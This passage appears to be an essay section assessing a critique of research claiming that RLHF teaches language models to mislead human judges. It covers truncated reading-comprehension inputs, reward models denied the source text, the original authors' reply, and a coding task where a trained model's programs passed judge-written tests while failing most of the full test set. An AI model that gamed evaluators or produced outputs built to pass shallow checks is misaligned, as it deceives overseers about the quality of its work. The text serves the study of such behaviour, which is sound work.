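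In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the question task. The program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could reward only persuasive arguments.

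Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both networks the full story. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the story as in the original study but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the task-specific version. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

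The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that truncation is common in RLHF software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real judges don't have time to check long documents. They have a point, because the 2019 labelers also rewarded summaries without checking them fully. But a hurried labeler still sees part of the source, and Ziegler and colleagues' reward model was given the same post or article as the policy. The question task shows what happens when a reward can't depend on the truth, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models deceptive.

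The programming result is more convincing. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward was also closer to the labelers' shortcut in 2019, because both were quick checks that a bad output could pass. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test its judge tried. The trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.
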